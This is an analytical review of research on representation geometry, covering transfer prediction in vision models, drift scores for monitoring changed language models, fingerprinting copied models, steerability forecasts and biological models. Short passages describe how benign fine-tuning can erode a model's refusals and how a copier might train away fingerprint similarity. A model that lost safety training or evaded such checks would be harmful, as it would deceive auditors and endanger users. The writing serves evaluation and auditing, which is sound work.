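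Low-variance directions add little to the participation ratio, even when there are many of them. A cloud with one variance of 9 and a hundred variances of 0.01 has a participation ratio of 100/81.01, or 1.23. Numerical rank, another common measure, is the number of directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest, which is 101 for the same cloud. Chou and colleagues compute both measures separately for each class and average the results. Unlike effective dimension, neither measure depends on where the other classes lie.

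### Forecasting transfer from the original classes

Chou and colleagues first trained convolutional networks of several designs on CIFAR-10. For each pairing of a design with one of two training algorithms, they trained 48 networks, covering every combination of four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds. All the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images. Their accuracy on new images of the same ten classes, which the researchers call in-distribution accuracy, was between 88% and 95%.

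The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its features to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, none of which occur in CIFAR-10. They tried to predict the probe's accuracy on test images from candidate markers, which they computed using only CIFAR-10 images.

Networks with nearly the same in-distribution accuracy differed a lot on the new classes. In-distribution accuracy predicted these differences weakly and inconsistently, as did simple statistics such as the share of active units or the average distance between points. Effective dimension, utility and participation ratio were strong predictors across all the designs. They remained predictive when the researchers varied the size of the network, changed the training algorithm, or replaced CIFAR-100 with shrunken images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Numerical rank predicted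 the differences well in most settings but failed in a few, including one of the VGG networks.

Higher dimension and higher utility were associated with better transfer. This is consistent with the formula, in which a lower dimension makes classes easier to separate, because the formula concerns the classes that the network already knows. A network that only has to tell dogs from cats can ignore whatever distinguishes a spaniel from a terrier and map all dogs to nearly the same point. This doesn't hurt its performance on the original task, but it leaves very little information for a later classifier of dog breeds to use.

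Chou and colleagues describe this as overspecialisation and connect it with shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a convenient cue such as the grass behind a cow. This is plausible, but they did not identify which cues the networks used.

Untrained networks produce clouds of very high dimension but generalise badly, so comparing dimension only makes sense among networks that have learned the original task about equally well. Chou and colleagues also cite Ansuini and others, who found that networks with lower-dimensional final layers were more accurate on familiar classes. Whether high dimension is a good sign can therefore depend on the outcome being predicted.

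### Choosing between two sets of published weights

A harder test used 20 architectures from the PyTorch library, each with two sets of weights, v1 and v2. The v2 weights always have higher accuracy on ImageNet, the original task for this test. However, the two sets come from different training recipes, whose details are often unclear to users. Chou and colleagues measured effective dimension and utility on ImageNet images, then trained linear probes for nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft, food and skin lesions. If one set of weights had both a higher dimension and a higher utility than the other, each by more than the combined standard errors, they predicted that it would transfer better. Otherwise they made no prediction.

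Three of the architectures show the range of results. The last four columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Architecture | Weights | Dimension | Utility | ImageNet | Flowers | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet_X 1.6GF | v1 | 11.35 | 0.935 | 77.0 | 88.3 | 54.0 | 40.4 |
| RegNet_X 1.6GF | v2 | 9.19 | 0.908 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 40.5 | 23.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | v1 | 9.19 | 0.914 | 78.5 | 81.1 | 42.3 | 27.6 |
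| Wide ResNet-50 | v2 | 10.59 | 0.925 | 81.6 | 82.3 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | v1 | 9.89 | 0.946 | 85.7 | 99.6 | 85.5 | 46.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | v2 | 8.32 | 0.907 | 88.6 | 99.6 | 88.9 | 55.2 |

The RegNet's newer weights scored less than three points higher than the older ones on ImageNet but more than 17 points lower on aircraft, and the geometry correctly predicted which set would transfer better. It was also right about the Wide ResNet. For ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, it was right on only one of the nine datasets.

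Overall, the rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%, compared with 37% for choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy. The 126 comparisons correspond to 14 architectures with a verdict, although the paper's text gives the number as 15.

The contrast between 73% and 37% overstates what geometry added. The second figure matches 67 correct choices out of 180, which covers all 20 architectures on nine datasets, including architectures for which the geometric rule made no prediction. On the 126 comparisons where it did, the published accuracies imply that choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have been right about 32% of the time. A score that far below half means that the v2 weights usually transfer worse. Always choosing v1, without using geometry, would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The geometric rule was right in seven more, and that gain came entirely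 from the Wide ResNet, the only architecture for which it preferred v2.

Nobody could have known in advance that v1 was the better choice, and the geometry indicated this without any images from the new tasks. But one architecture is very weak evidence that geometry can identify the exceptions. The 126 comparisons are also far from independent, because eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets, a family of closely related networks.

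Chou and colleagues tried other markers on the same models, including participation ratio, numerical rank and a measure of how small the spread within classes is compared with the spread between them. Alone or in pairs, these markers scored between 62% and 76%, and some did slightly better than the original pair, so the forecast doesn't seem to depend on how the capacity theory weights points. However, the forecast requires the features to stay frozen. When the researchers retrained whole networks on flowers and cars, v1 and v2 ended at similar accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster at the start.

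### Strong transfer with low stability

Raju's *Geometric Stability*, the paper that introduced Shesha, includes a benchmark of 170 pretrained vision models. The benchmark measures a different property using Shesha, the agreement between the distances computed from two random halves of a model's features. The models belong to 36 families, and the six datasets cover small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), flowers, textures, satellite images and pets.

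The benchmark measures transfer with LogME, the logarithm of the maximum evidence, which estimates how well a model's features suit a task without training a classifier. It assumes that each label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. It then asks how probable the actual labels are, averaged over all possible weights:

p(y | F) = ∫ p(y | F, w) p(w) dw

Here F is the table of features, y the labels and w the weights. LogME chooses the noise level and typical weight size that maximize this probability, then takes the logarithm and divides by the number of images. Suppose two models both allow a perfect classifier. The first has widely separated classes, so many settings of the weights work, while the second needs one precise setting. The first gets the higher LogME. Because the calculation uses labels from the new task, Raju treats it as a measure of task alignment, and it can't replace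 a forecast made before anyone has labelled data.

The most striking case is DINOv2, a family of models that Meta trained on images without labels. The table shows where its largest version ranks among the 170 models.

| Dataset | Transfer rank (LogME) | Stability rank | Shesha |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 160 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 158 | 0.32 |
| Flowers | 3 | 168 | 0.15 |
| Textures | 30 | 129 | 0.50 |
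| Satellite images | 16 | 4 | 0.99 |
| Pets | 30 | 141 | 0.57 |

DINOv2 transfers well on every dataset, yet its stability is in the bottom quarter on all but the satellite images. When Raju repeated the CIFAR-10 analysis with three different sets of random halves, one large DINOv2 model came last every time, so the choice of halves does not explain the low stability.

DINOv2 also has the highest participation ratio in the benchmark, so a collapse into a few directions cannot explain its low stability. Across the benchmark, Shesha and participation ratio are negatively correlated, at −0.36 on average. This may be because, when variance is spread over many directions, each half of the features captures a different part of it. Work by Chou and colleagues suggests that such a spread can help transfer, though they measured it within classes. If so, DINOv2's two results are compatible.

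Its successor, DINOv3, is much more stable and still transfers well. Its training included Gram anchoring, which keeps the dot products between the features of image patches close to those of an earlier version of the model. This step may have made the model more stable, but other parts of the training changed too. Rotating the axes mixes the features and so changes what each random half contains. This can alter the Shesha score but not the dot products, so it isn't obvious why anchoring the dot products would raise the score. Raju says that only a controlled experiment on a fixed architecture could show whether Gram anchoring was the cause.

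### How the "geometric tax" became a description

The first version of Raju's paper, from January 2026, generalized from DINOv2. It proposed that training for the best possible transfer incurs a "geometric tax" by collapsing the structure that stability requires. In support, it reported correlations between stability and LogME of −0.17 on CIFAR-100 and −0.44 on pets. However, the correlation was practically zero on CIFAR-10 and +0.45 on satellite images. The paper still advised readers to prefer models with high Shesha scores for safety-critical uses.

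The revised version withdraws the general claim. Across model families, the correlation between transfer and stability is +0.21, which is not statistically significant, and a trade-off would make it negative. Models in the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn by matching images with text, often score well on both. Raju now uses "geometric tax" only as a label for models such as DINOv2 that transfer well but have comparatively low stability, and says the benchmark does not show that the tax is inevitable.

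The revised analysis also narrowed a claim about architecture. The first version reported that networks that process images at several scales were more stable than single-scale networks on five of the six datasets. In the revision, this advantage is significant only on the flowers dataset.

### Predicting whether probes agree

Shesha might be more useful for predicting an outcome closer to what it measures. If two halves of a model's features arrange the images differently, classifiers trained on different halves might also differ in accuracy. To test this, Raju trained linear probes on 100 random halves of each model's features and took the standard deviation of their accuracy. If Shesha predicts this variation, models with higher scores should have smaller standard deviations, so the correlation should be negative.

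The table shows the rank correlations with this standard deviation. The last two columns are partial correlations, which measure each relationship after accounting for the other score.

| Dataset | Shesha alone | Shesha, accounting for LogME | LogME, accounting for Shesha |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.29 | −0.32 | −0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.34 | −0.51 | −0.86 |
| Textures | −0.41 | −0.37 | −0.51 |
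| Satellite images | −0.69 | −0.45 | −0.72 |
| Flowers | +0.38 | +0.09 | −0.83 |
| Pets | −0.12 | −0.35 | −0.71 |

When Shesha is considered alone, higher stability goes with less steady probes on flowers, the opposite of the expected pattern, and there is no clear relationship on pets. After controlling for LogME, higher stability goes with steadier probes on five of the six datasets, and the reversal on flowers largely disappears. But LogME is more strongly related to probe steadiness than Shesha is on all six, and by a wide margin on most of them.

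LogME may succeed partly because probes that are nearly always right have little room to vary. Raju partly addressed this problem for Shesha by controlling for the probes' average accuracy. The correlation with stability then stayed clearly negative on four datasets, but was not significant on flowers or pets. Shesha therefore seems to add some information about sensitivity to the choice of features, though an auditor who can compute LogME should check it first.

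### Neither approach forecasts errors on damaged images

Transfer involves new classes, but a deployed classifier may instead receive images of the old classes degraded by fog, sensor noise or heavy compression. Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on such images, using the original classifiers. Ordinary in-distribution accuracy was the best predictor, though not always a reliable one, and the link found in transfer between compressed clouds and failure did not hold.

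Raju found no consistent relationship between a model's Shesha score and its robustness to corrupted images either, and concluded that Shesha is not a general robustness score. This result removes much of the basis for the earlier advice on safety-critical uses.

Fog shifts the point that represents each image, and the classifier fails when that shift carries the point across a boundary. From clean images, an auditor can measure how far a point is from the boundary, but not how far or in which direction fog will push it. The auditor could measure the shift by running foggy images through the network, but if those images have labels, it is simpler to count the errors.

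### Why might class labels help?

The markers that forecast transfer all used class labels, if only to group the images, while Shesha used none. One advantage of labels is that they separate variation within classes from variation between them. Suppose a network maps all the images in each of ten classes to a single point, and the ten points are equally far apart. The whole cloud has a participation ratio of 9, because the points spread evenly over nine directions. Examining each class separately would show that all variation within the classes has disappeared, which the overall ratio doesn't show.

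Shesha also depends on the choice of axes, which mostly doesn't matter for transfer. However the features are rotated, a linear classifier that can use all of them can adjust its weights to reach the same best accuracy. Two models can therefore be equally good for transfer but have different Shesha scores, which would limit Shesha as a predictor of transfer even if it used labels.

Labels may not always be essential. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, examined 52 pretrained ImageNet models from 13 architecture families and found that effective dimension was related to performance even when computed without labels. Chou and colleagues mostly compared versions of the same architecture, whereas Raju compared models that differ in design, size, training data and objective. Nobody has yet tested all these measures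 on the same models against the same outcome, so it is too early to say that labels make the difference.

### From many models to a single one

A correlation across models can help someone choose between candidates, but it does not establish a safe value for any one of them. In the results of Chou and colleagues, the v1 weights of MobileNet have the highest effective dimension of any model with a verdict, 13.07, and reach 53% on cars. The v2 weights of ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, have the lowest, 6.49, and reach 87%. Choosing the model with the higher dimension would therefore mean choosing the much worse one for that task. Effective dimension may be informative within an architecture, where most other things are equal, but misleading across architectures.

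A model's score can also vary greatly between sets of images. The largest DINOv2 model has a Shesha of 0.99 on satellite images and 0.15 on flowers, so calling it stable or unstable means little without naming the images.

These correlations also do not show that changing the geometry of a particular model would improve it. A training recipe might raise the dimension of the clouds and improve transfer through separate mechanisms, in which case raising the dimension directly would not improve transfer. Chou and colleagues leave such interventions to future work.

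For now, geometry is a reasonable way to choose between two sets of frozen weights for the same architecture when no labelled images from the new task are available. With a few hundred labelled images, training a probe for each set of weights takes little compute and measures transfer directly.

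## Can geometry show that a language model has changed, or whether it can be steered?

Developers keep changing a language model after its initial training, by teaching it to follow instructions, compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, or adapting it to legal or medical text. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) proposes two geometric checks. Before release, a score that uses labels is meant to predict whether steering will work. After release, a score without labels is meant to warn that the model's representations have drifted. The experiments show that geometric measures can detect changes to a model, and that larger changes usually go with lower accuracy when the weights are damaged at random. They do not show that the proposed drift score works better than CKA, and the steering result mostly reflects how well a model separates classes.

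### How the drift score works

To measure drift, Raju gives the same prompts to the old and new versions of a model, builds an RDM of cosine distances for each, and computes

drift = 1 − ρ(RDM_old, RDM_new)

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. If the two RDMs correlate at 0.75, the drift is 25%, which does not mean that a quarter of the model has changed. The formula is the RSA score subtracted from 1. Raju calls it Shesha, but unlike the feature-split score in the vision benchmark, it compares two models.

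The main experiment compared 23 pairs of models from 11 families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The models had 0.14 to 7 billion parameters. In nearly every pair, one was a base model, trained only to predict text, and the other was the same model after further training to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The 200 prompts were divided equally among factual statements, descriptions of scenes, requests for explanations and casual conversation. For each prompt, Raju averaged the final layer's activations over all tokens (words or parts of words) and scaled the result to length 1.

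The RSA-based drift averaged 25.1%, compared with 12.9% for the equivalent score based on CKA (1 minus debiased CKA). It ranged from 10.3% to 41.6% across pairs and was higher than the CKA-based score in every pair. The gap was largest for the Llama family, at 34.0% against 6.5%, and smallest for BLOOM, where the RSA-based drift was 1.14 times the CKA-based score.

### What would count as a large change?

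The experiment has no reference value for harmless differences between models, although one of its pairs suggests one. EleutherAI, a research group, trained Pythia-1B and Pythia-1B-deduped with the same design, but removed duplicates from the second model's training text. Neither was instruction-tuned, yet the drift between them was 10.6%, about the same as instruction tuning caused in the smallest Qwen2 model (10.9%) and in the larger of the two BLOOM models (10.3%). A drift of 10% therefore need not mean that a model has learned to follow instructions. One pair is not enough to set a threshold, but a set of such pairs would provide one.

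Raju also applied each model's chat template if it had one. A chat template is fixed text placed around a prompt to mark who is speaking, and many base models have none. When the base model in a pair has no template, the two models receive different text, so some of the measured drift may come from the input rather than the training. Running both models on the bare prompts would show how much.

The experiment also did not measure the models' behavior, so the 25.1% figure describes only a change in geometry and does not show whether the models' answers got better or worse.

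### Why the score is higher than CKA's

Raju attributes the gap to rotations, arguing that CKA ignores them and so misses how fine-tuning redistributes information across a model's features, while Shesha detects it. This explanation holds for the feature-split score, but the drift formula compares two complete RDMs, which a rotation leaves unchanged. If instruction tuning had only rotated the axes, drift would be zero under both CKA and Shesha.

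The rows of these embeddings have length 1, so the squared Euclidean distance between any two is exactly twice their cosine distance. By Williams's result, CKA could therefore be calculated from the same RDMs that Raju correlates. The two scores differ only in how they summarise the distances, since RSA ranks them and CKA gives more weight to the directions with the most variance.

A higher percentage doesn't make a score more sensitive either. If two RDMs correlate at 0.9, then 1 − 0.9 gives a drift of 10% and 1 − 0.9² gives 19%, but the second figure adds no information. Comparing how the scores respond to the same known change is more useful. Raju did this with three kinds of change: random noise in the weights, scaled to their standard deviation; quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits; and random LoRA adapters. LoRA normally fine-tunes a model by training small extra matrices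 and adding them to its weights, but here the matrices were untrained. The table combines results from *The Geometric Canary* with some from the first version of *Geometric Stability*, where most of these experiments originally appeared.

| Change to the model | Inputs | RSA drift | CKA drift | Procrustes drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning (average of 23 pairs) | Prompts | 25.1% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
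| Weight noise of 0.10 | Prompts | 11.9% | 7.4% | 14.1% |
| Weight noise of 0.50 | Prompts | 71.6% | 43.0% | 41.4% |
| 4-bit quantisation | Prompts | 6.2% | 4.2% | 9.7% |
| Random adapters, rank 64 | Prompts | 15.3% | 8.8% | 13.9% |
| Random adapters, rank 64 | Film reviews | 18.5% | 17.5% | 25.5% |

RSA drift was between 1.5 and 1.7 times CKA drift at every noise level Raju tested on the prompts. Pure noise therefore also produces much of the twofold gap seen with instruction tuning. With random adapters and sentences from film reviews, the gap nearly disappears.

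The Llama result is harder to dismiss, because a ratio of 5.2 is far outside the range for noise. Instruction tuning may have reordered many of the smaller distances in these models while leaving the largest directions in place, and the chat templates may also have contributed. The difference between the scores is worth testing under controlled conditions.

The ratio of the two scores was 2.37 for factual prompts and 1.44 for instructions. Raju also concludes from this that instruction tuning reorganised the model more broadly for inputs unlike those it was trained on. But the ratio also falls when CKA drift rises, so it doesn't show which prompts changed the most. The drift figures for each type of prompt would be the right ones to compare.

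### Does drift track lost accuracy?

The noise experiments compared drift with a measured outcome, the loss of accuracy on a classification task. Raju took 26 sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector for uses such as search, and added noise to their weights at 51 levels from 0 to 0.50. At each level, Raju trained a simple classifier on the noisy embeddings to tell positive from negative film reviews in SST-2, a standard collection of short excerpts. The rank correlation between drift and lost accuracy was 0.927 for the RSA-based score, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes.

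All three scores evidently work, and about equally well. The correlations are high partly because the noise ranges from none to enough to cause severe damage. More noise raises drift and lowers accuracy, so almost anything that rises steadily with noise, including the noise level itself, would correlate with lost accuracy. The test also made accuracy easier to maintain, because the classifier could adapt to each noisy version of a model. A company that keeps its old classifier after a model update might lose accuracy sooner.

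In 15 text-generating language models, the correlations for all three scores were again above 0.9 under weight noise, but fell to between 0.67 and 0.68 with random adapters. Quantisation reduced accuracy too little for a correlation to mean much. Real fine-tuning differs from all of these changes because it moves the weights in directions that improve performance on some task, so a model can drift a long way while getting better.

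### Early warnings

Raju counted a warning when a score passed 5%. In the 26 sentence-embedding models, the RSA-based score gave a warning at a lower noise level than CKA in 19 and at the same level in the other seven. The average noise level at warning was 0.123 for RSA and 0.136 for CKA. At a noise level of 0.10, accuracy had fallen by only 0.4 percentage points on average, so warnings often came before much damage was visible.

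RSA's lead over CKA depends on giving both scores the same threshold, although CKA gives lower values for the same noise. Averaged over the models, CKA drift reached 3.1% at a noise level of 0.09, while RSA drift only passed 5% at 0.10. Lowering CKA's threshold to 3% would reverse the order of these averages. RSA's lead also did not hold in the 15 text-generating models, where CKA crossed the threshold slightly earlier, at an average noise level of 0.117 against 0.120. Procrustes crossed it much earlier than both in each experiment, at about 0.04.

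The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) gives a comparison that doesn't depend on a threshold. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen damaged model has a higher drift score than a randomly chosen undamaged one. Raju calculated it for the random adapters, counting a model as damaged if its accuracy fell by more than one percentage point. The AUC was 0.990 for RSA, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA.

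These differences are tiny. The experiment had 15 models with 11 adapter settings each, or 165 cases, of which 124 were undamaged according to one of the paper's figures. That leaves 41 damaged cases and 5,084 possible pairs of one damaged and one undamaged case, so a difference of 0.003 amounts to about 15 pairs. Raju also reports that, with false alarms held to 5%, RSA detected 90.2% of the damaged cases and Procrustes 85.4%. These percentages correspond to 37 and 35 of the 41 cases.

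### False alarms

Procrustes gives early warnings but also raises many false alarms. The paper's text puts its false alarm rate at 44% of undamaged cases, compared with 7.3% for both RSA and CKA. A figure in the same paper gives 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for RSA, or 48 and 8 alarms in 124 cases. The same numbers of alarms in 109 cases would give the percentages in the text, so Raju may have included different cases in the two calculations. Either way, Procrustes raised six times as many false alarms as RSA.

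Most of this difference again comes from the scores' different scales. With the smallest adapters, accuracy barely changed, yet Procrustes drift was 1.50% and RSA drift was 0.04%, so a threshold that suits RSA is too low for Procrustes. AUC does not depend on a shared threshold, and by that measure Procrustes separates damaged from undamaged models as well as the other scores do.

RSA has the same problem with quantisation. Storing weights in 4 bits caused a drift of 6.2% on the prompts, enough to trigger a 5% alarm. On the film reviews the drift was 3.6%, and accuracy fell by only 0.21 percentage points. (*The Geometric Canary* quotes the film-review figures when describing the experiment with prompts.) The same compression can therefore pass or fail depending on which sentences the auditor uses.

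Raju recommends the RSA-based score as the main monitor, with CKA as a conservative check. The evidence supports a weaker recommendation, to use any of the three measures and set its threshold using updates already known to be harmless, on the inputs that matter. Whether an alarm is false also depends on what the supplier claims. A small Procrustes drift with no change in accuracy is evidence against a claim that the model is unchanged, but it is a false alarm if the supplier claims only that the model still works.

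### Tracing where a model came from

A score that changes little under fine-tuning is useful for a different audit, in which developers who have published a model's weights check whether someone else's product is a modified copy. Fine-tuning, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and merging with another model can defeat fingerprints based on weights, so *REEF* (2024) proposes comparing representations instead. The method runs the suspect model and the original on the same inputs and computes the CKA between their representations, according to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025).

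CKA is unaffected by rotation, which is an advantage here because a copier could reorder or rotate a model's internal features without changing its answers. Raju's figures also give some idea of how much similarity survives instruction tuning, with an average CKA of 0.87 (a drift of 12.9%) and a lowest value of 0.68 in any pair.

But the two Pythia models have the highest CKA of all 23 pairs, 0.965, and neither is a modified copy of the other. An auditor who treated high similarity as proof of copying would misclassify this pair. Shared design and training text can evidently produce as much similarity as copying does, so a fingerprinting test needs a reference group of independently trained models whose designs and training text are as similar as possible.

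Ordinary CKA, which lacks the correction for bias, would be especially risky. By Murphy and colleagues' approximation, two tables of random numbers, each with 200 inputs and 4,096 features, would score about 0.95. A determined copier could also remove the similarity through training, as Davari and colleagues did between the layers of an image classifier, although this may not be as easy in a large language model.

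### A score for steerability

The other half of *The Geometric Canary* concerns steering, for example adding a vector to a model's activations to make its answers more positive. This works better for some models and behaviours than for others, so a forecast would save effort. Raju's forecast uses supervised Shesha:

supervised Shesha = ρ(RDM_model, RDM_labels)

The label RDM contains 0 for each pair of sentences with the same label and the same positive number for each pair with different labels. For the toy network with a cat, a dog, a car and a truck, the two distances within a category are 0.04 and 0.40, and the four between categories range from 0.72 to 1.80. The score is 0.83, which is the highest possible for these labels because the label RDM has many ties and the model RDM has none.

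The label RDM has only two values, so the score depends only on how often two sentences from different classes are farther apart than two from the same class. It therefore measures class separation. Raju interprets it as the reliability of the class structure under perturbation, but the formula does not split, resample or perturb the data. The paper also defines a variant that would test reliability directly, by repeatedly drawing part of the data and checking whether the best direction for separating the classes stays the same. Raju reports no steering results for that variant.

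The tests used 69 sentence-embedding models on artificial sentences about sentiment, and 35 on two standard datasets, SST-2 and MNLI. The SST-2 task was again to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The MNLI task is to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. These models are small, and even Raju's "large" group begins at 120 million parameters.

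The table shows how well each score, computed on one part of the data, predicted the steering effect on another part. The Fisher discriminant compares the variance between classes with the variance within them. The silhouette score compares each point's distance to its own class with its distance to the nearest other class. "Procrustes fit" measures how closely rotation can align the embeddings with an ideal arrangement that has one point per class.

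| | Artificial sentences | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised Shesha | 0.894 | 0.962 | 0.974 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.888 | 0.885 | 0.952 |
| Silhouette score | 0.889 | 0.884 | 0.650 |
| Procrustes fit to the labels | 0.797 | 0.976 | 0.886 |
| Feature-split Shesha (no labels) | 0.767 | 0.103 | 0.221 |
| Supervised Shesha, partial correlation | 0.665 | 0.764 | 0.620 |
| Feature-split Shesha, partial correlation | 0.053 | −0.036 | 0.100 |

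Supervised Shesha still has a substantial correlation after controlling for the Fisher discriminant and the silhouette score, which Raju takes as evidence that stability matters beyond separation. A simpler reading is that supervised Shesha is a third measure of separation, based on ranks, and contains information that the other two don't. The Procrustes fit also keeps a partial correlation of about 0.5 on the two real datasets, and it has the highest raw correlation on SST-2.

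Some of the MNLI figures need checking. In the January paper, the raw correlations were 0.956 for supervised Shesha and 0.354 for the version without labels. Both are different in the April tables, but the partial correlations, which depend on the raw ones, are the same to three decimals. The April text still gives 0.35 for the version without labels.

### Moving a threshold

The outcome in these tests is quite different from changing what a model writes. Raju trained a linear probe on a model's embeddings, took the probe's weight vector w, and moved every test embedding e a distance α along it, with α between −2 and 2. The steering effect was the largest loss of accuracy by the same probe. For the two-class tasks, the probe classifies a sentence by the sign of w·e + b, where b is a constant. After the move, this becomes

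w·(e + αŵ) + b = (w·e + b) + α‖w‖

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1. Every sentence's score changes by the same amount, α‖w‖. Moving the embeddings therefore has exactly the same effect as leaving them alone and changing the probe's constant b. The model plays no part after it has produced the embeddings, so the test can't show whether its processing would hold up or break down under steering.

The formula also explains much of the high correlation. If the move is large enough, the probe classifies every sentence as positive, and its accuracy on a balanced test falls to 50%. A probe that starts at 90% can lose 40 points this way, while one that starts at 65% can lose only 15. Models that separate the classes well start with higher accuracy, so they can lose more. On SST-2, the largest loss was 37 points, for a version of E5, and the smallest was 14.

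Raju reports that some models built for search classify competitively but lose little accuracy when their embeddings are moved, so starting accuracy may not explain everything. A partial correlation that controls for the probe's starting accuracy would show how much that accuracy leaves unexplained. For MNLI, there may be little to explain, since moving the embeddings along the probe's main direction did only 1.3 times as much damage as moving them in random directions. The ratio was 2.7 on SST-2 and 10.8 on the artificial sentences.

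Those artificial sentences also favour a high score. Each combines an opening, a noun and an adjective from short lists, as in "overall, the component was superb", which allows only 512 different sentences. Raju drew 1,000 sentences from these and split them into two halves, which must therefore share many sentences. Sentiment is also one of the few things that vary between the sentences, which helps explain why the score without labels reached 0.77 here but only 0.10 on SST-2.

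The failure on SST-2 is the more useful result. Real film reviews differ in length, subject and style as well as sentiment, and a score computed without labels cannot single out sentiment. Raju contrasts steering, where label-free stability fails, with drift detection, where it succeeds. However, the steering tests used the feature-split score and the drift tests used RSA between two models, so the contrast is between two different statistics.

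### Steering that changes a model's behaviour

Other researchers have looked for geometric predictors using steering vectors that act inside a language model. To make a vector, they typically record the activations for an example with the desired behaviour and a matching example without it, subtract the second from the first, and average the differences over many pairs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried seven ways of writing the prompts. All seven produced vectors that moved behaviour in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of what was intended.

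Steering worked better when the differences pointed in similar directions. This may be because their average is then close to each of them. For example, the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with each. The differences (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) average to (0.1, 0.3), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with each, so the average represents neither difference well and no single direction represents the behaviour.

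*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a follow-up, ranked 36 behaviour datasets by how well steering worked and compared 250 activation differences from each dataset with its steering vector. The differences aligned closely with the vector in the six most steerable datasets, and were scattered or even at right angles to it in the six least steerable. Datasets with closer alignment also had fewer samples that steering moved the wrong way.

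Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the activations with and without the behaviour were further apart. This gives some independent support to the class-separation part of Raju's result, although Raju compared how easily different models could be steered on a given task, while these studies compared how easily different behaviours could be steered. Someone about to use a steering vector can check how closely the activation differences used to compute it agree. This takes little extra computation because the activations are already available, and low agreement is a good reason to expect steering to work poorly.

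### When fine-tuning removes safety training

Fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can accidentally make it stop refusing dangerous requests. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain this using the geometry of the model's parameters rather than its activations. Each possible set of parameter values is a point in parameter space, and training traces a path through that space.

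Springer and colleagues argue that, contrary to a common view, fine-tuning can make a model less safe even if its updates start at right angles to the directions on which safe behaviour depends. In their account, the curvature of the fine-tuning objective bends the path of training towards those directions. They derive that the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time.

A simplified version of the argument gives the same exponent. If the path bends with constant acceleration a, it has moved ½at² in a sensitive direction after time t. If the harm grows with the square of that distance, with sharpness λ, it equals ½λ(½at²)², or λa²t⁴/8. After a tenth of the training, the harm would be one ten-thousandth of its final value, so an auditor who found no harm at that point would have learned very little about the final model.

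*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also examines parameters, using Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. It suggests that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of safety in place but changes the sensitivity of certain late parts of the network, disrupting the step that turns the representation into a refusal. If so, a model could still distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones internally while answering both.

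Supervised Shesha, computed on activations from before that step, could then stay high while refusals disappeared. A drift score might or might not change, depending on the layer and the prompts. None of the tests in *The Geometric Canary* measured refusals. An auditor who needs to know whether fine-tuning has weakened a model's safety training should send it dangerous requests and count the refusals, during the fine-tuning and at the end.

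## What do geometric audits find in models of DNA, proteins, cells and tissue?

Developers train biological foundation models on large amounts of raw data, such as genomes, protein sequences, gene activity in single cells, or microscope images of tissue. Models trained on sequences learn to fill in a part that the developers have hidden or cut off, much as language models do. Laboratories then reuse the internal representations for other purposes, such as judging whether a mutation causes disease. The outputs are hard to check, because nobody can tell by looking at a string of amino acids whether the protein would work in a cell, and finding out can take weeks of laboratory work. This makes a check on the internal geometry attractive, but it also leaves auditors with few known outcomes to compare the geometry with.

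### Does predicting symbols distort a continuous signal?

Most models of DNA and proteins work with discrete tokens, which are single letters, short runs of letters, or amino acids. In April 2026, Raju argued that training a model to pick the right token distorts its representation of anything that varies continuously, and called this distortion a tax. This differs from the "geometric tax" in the vision benchmark, which concerned transfer.

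Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, depends only on the probability that the model assigns to the correct token. Suppose that a measurement falls in bin 100 of 256. Two models that assign bin 100 the same probability get the same score, even if one puts the rest of its probability on bin 101 and the other puts it on bin 200. The objective therefore doesn't directly reward a model for representing neighbouring bins as neighbours.

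Raju tested this on simulated physical systems. Small networks received binned values and predicted the next bin. In a second version, the same networks predicted the next value as a number and were penalized for the squared error. Raju then corrupted some of the inputs and measured the Procrustes distance between the clean and corrupted representations. The table gives results for the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos.

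| Network | Corrupted inputs | Distortion, choosing a bin | Distortion, predicting a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1% | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Transformer | 10% | 0.316 | 0.111 |
| Hybrid (convolution and attention) | 1% | 0.072 | 0.0085 |
| Hybrid (convolution and attention) | 10% | 0.233 | 0.027 |

The headline figure of 8.5 times less distortion comes from the hybrid's improvement at 1%. This improvement is good evidence that the training objective affects how strongly noise disturbs a representation, but weaker evidence about tokens themselves, because both versions used binned inputs. The term "distortion" also overstates what was measured, since the measure compares a representation with a noisy copy of itself, not with the true geometry of the physical system.

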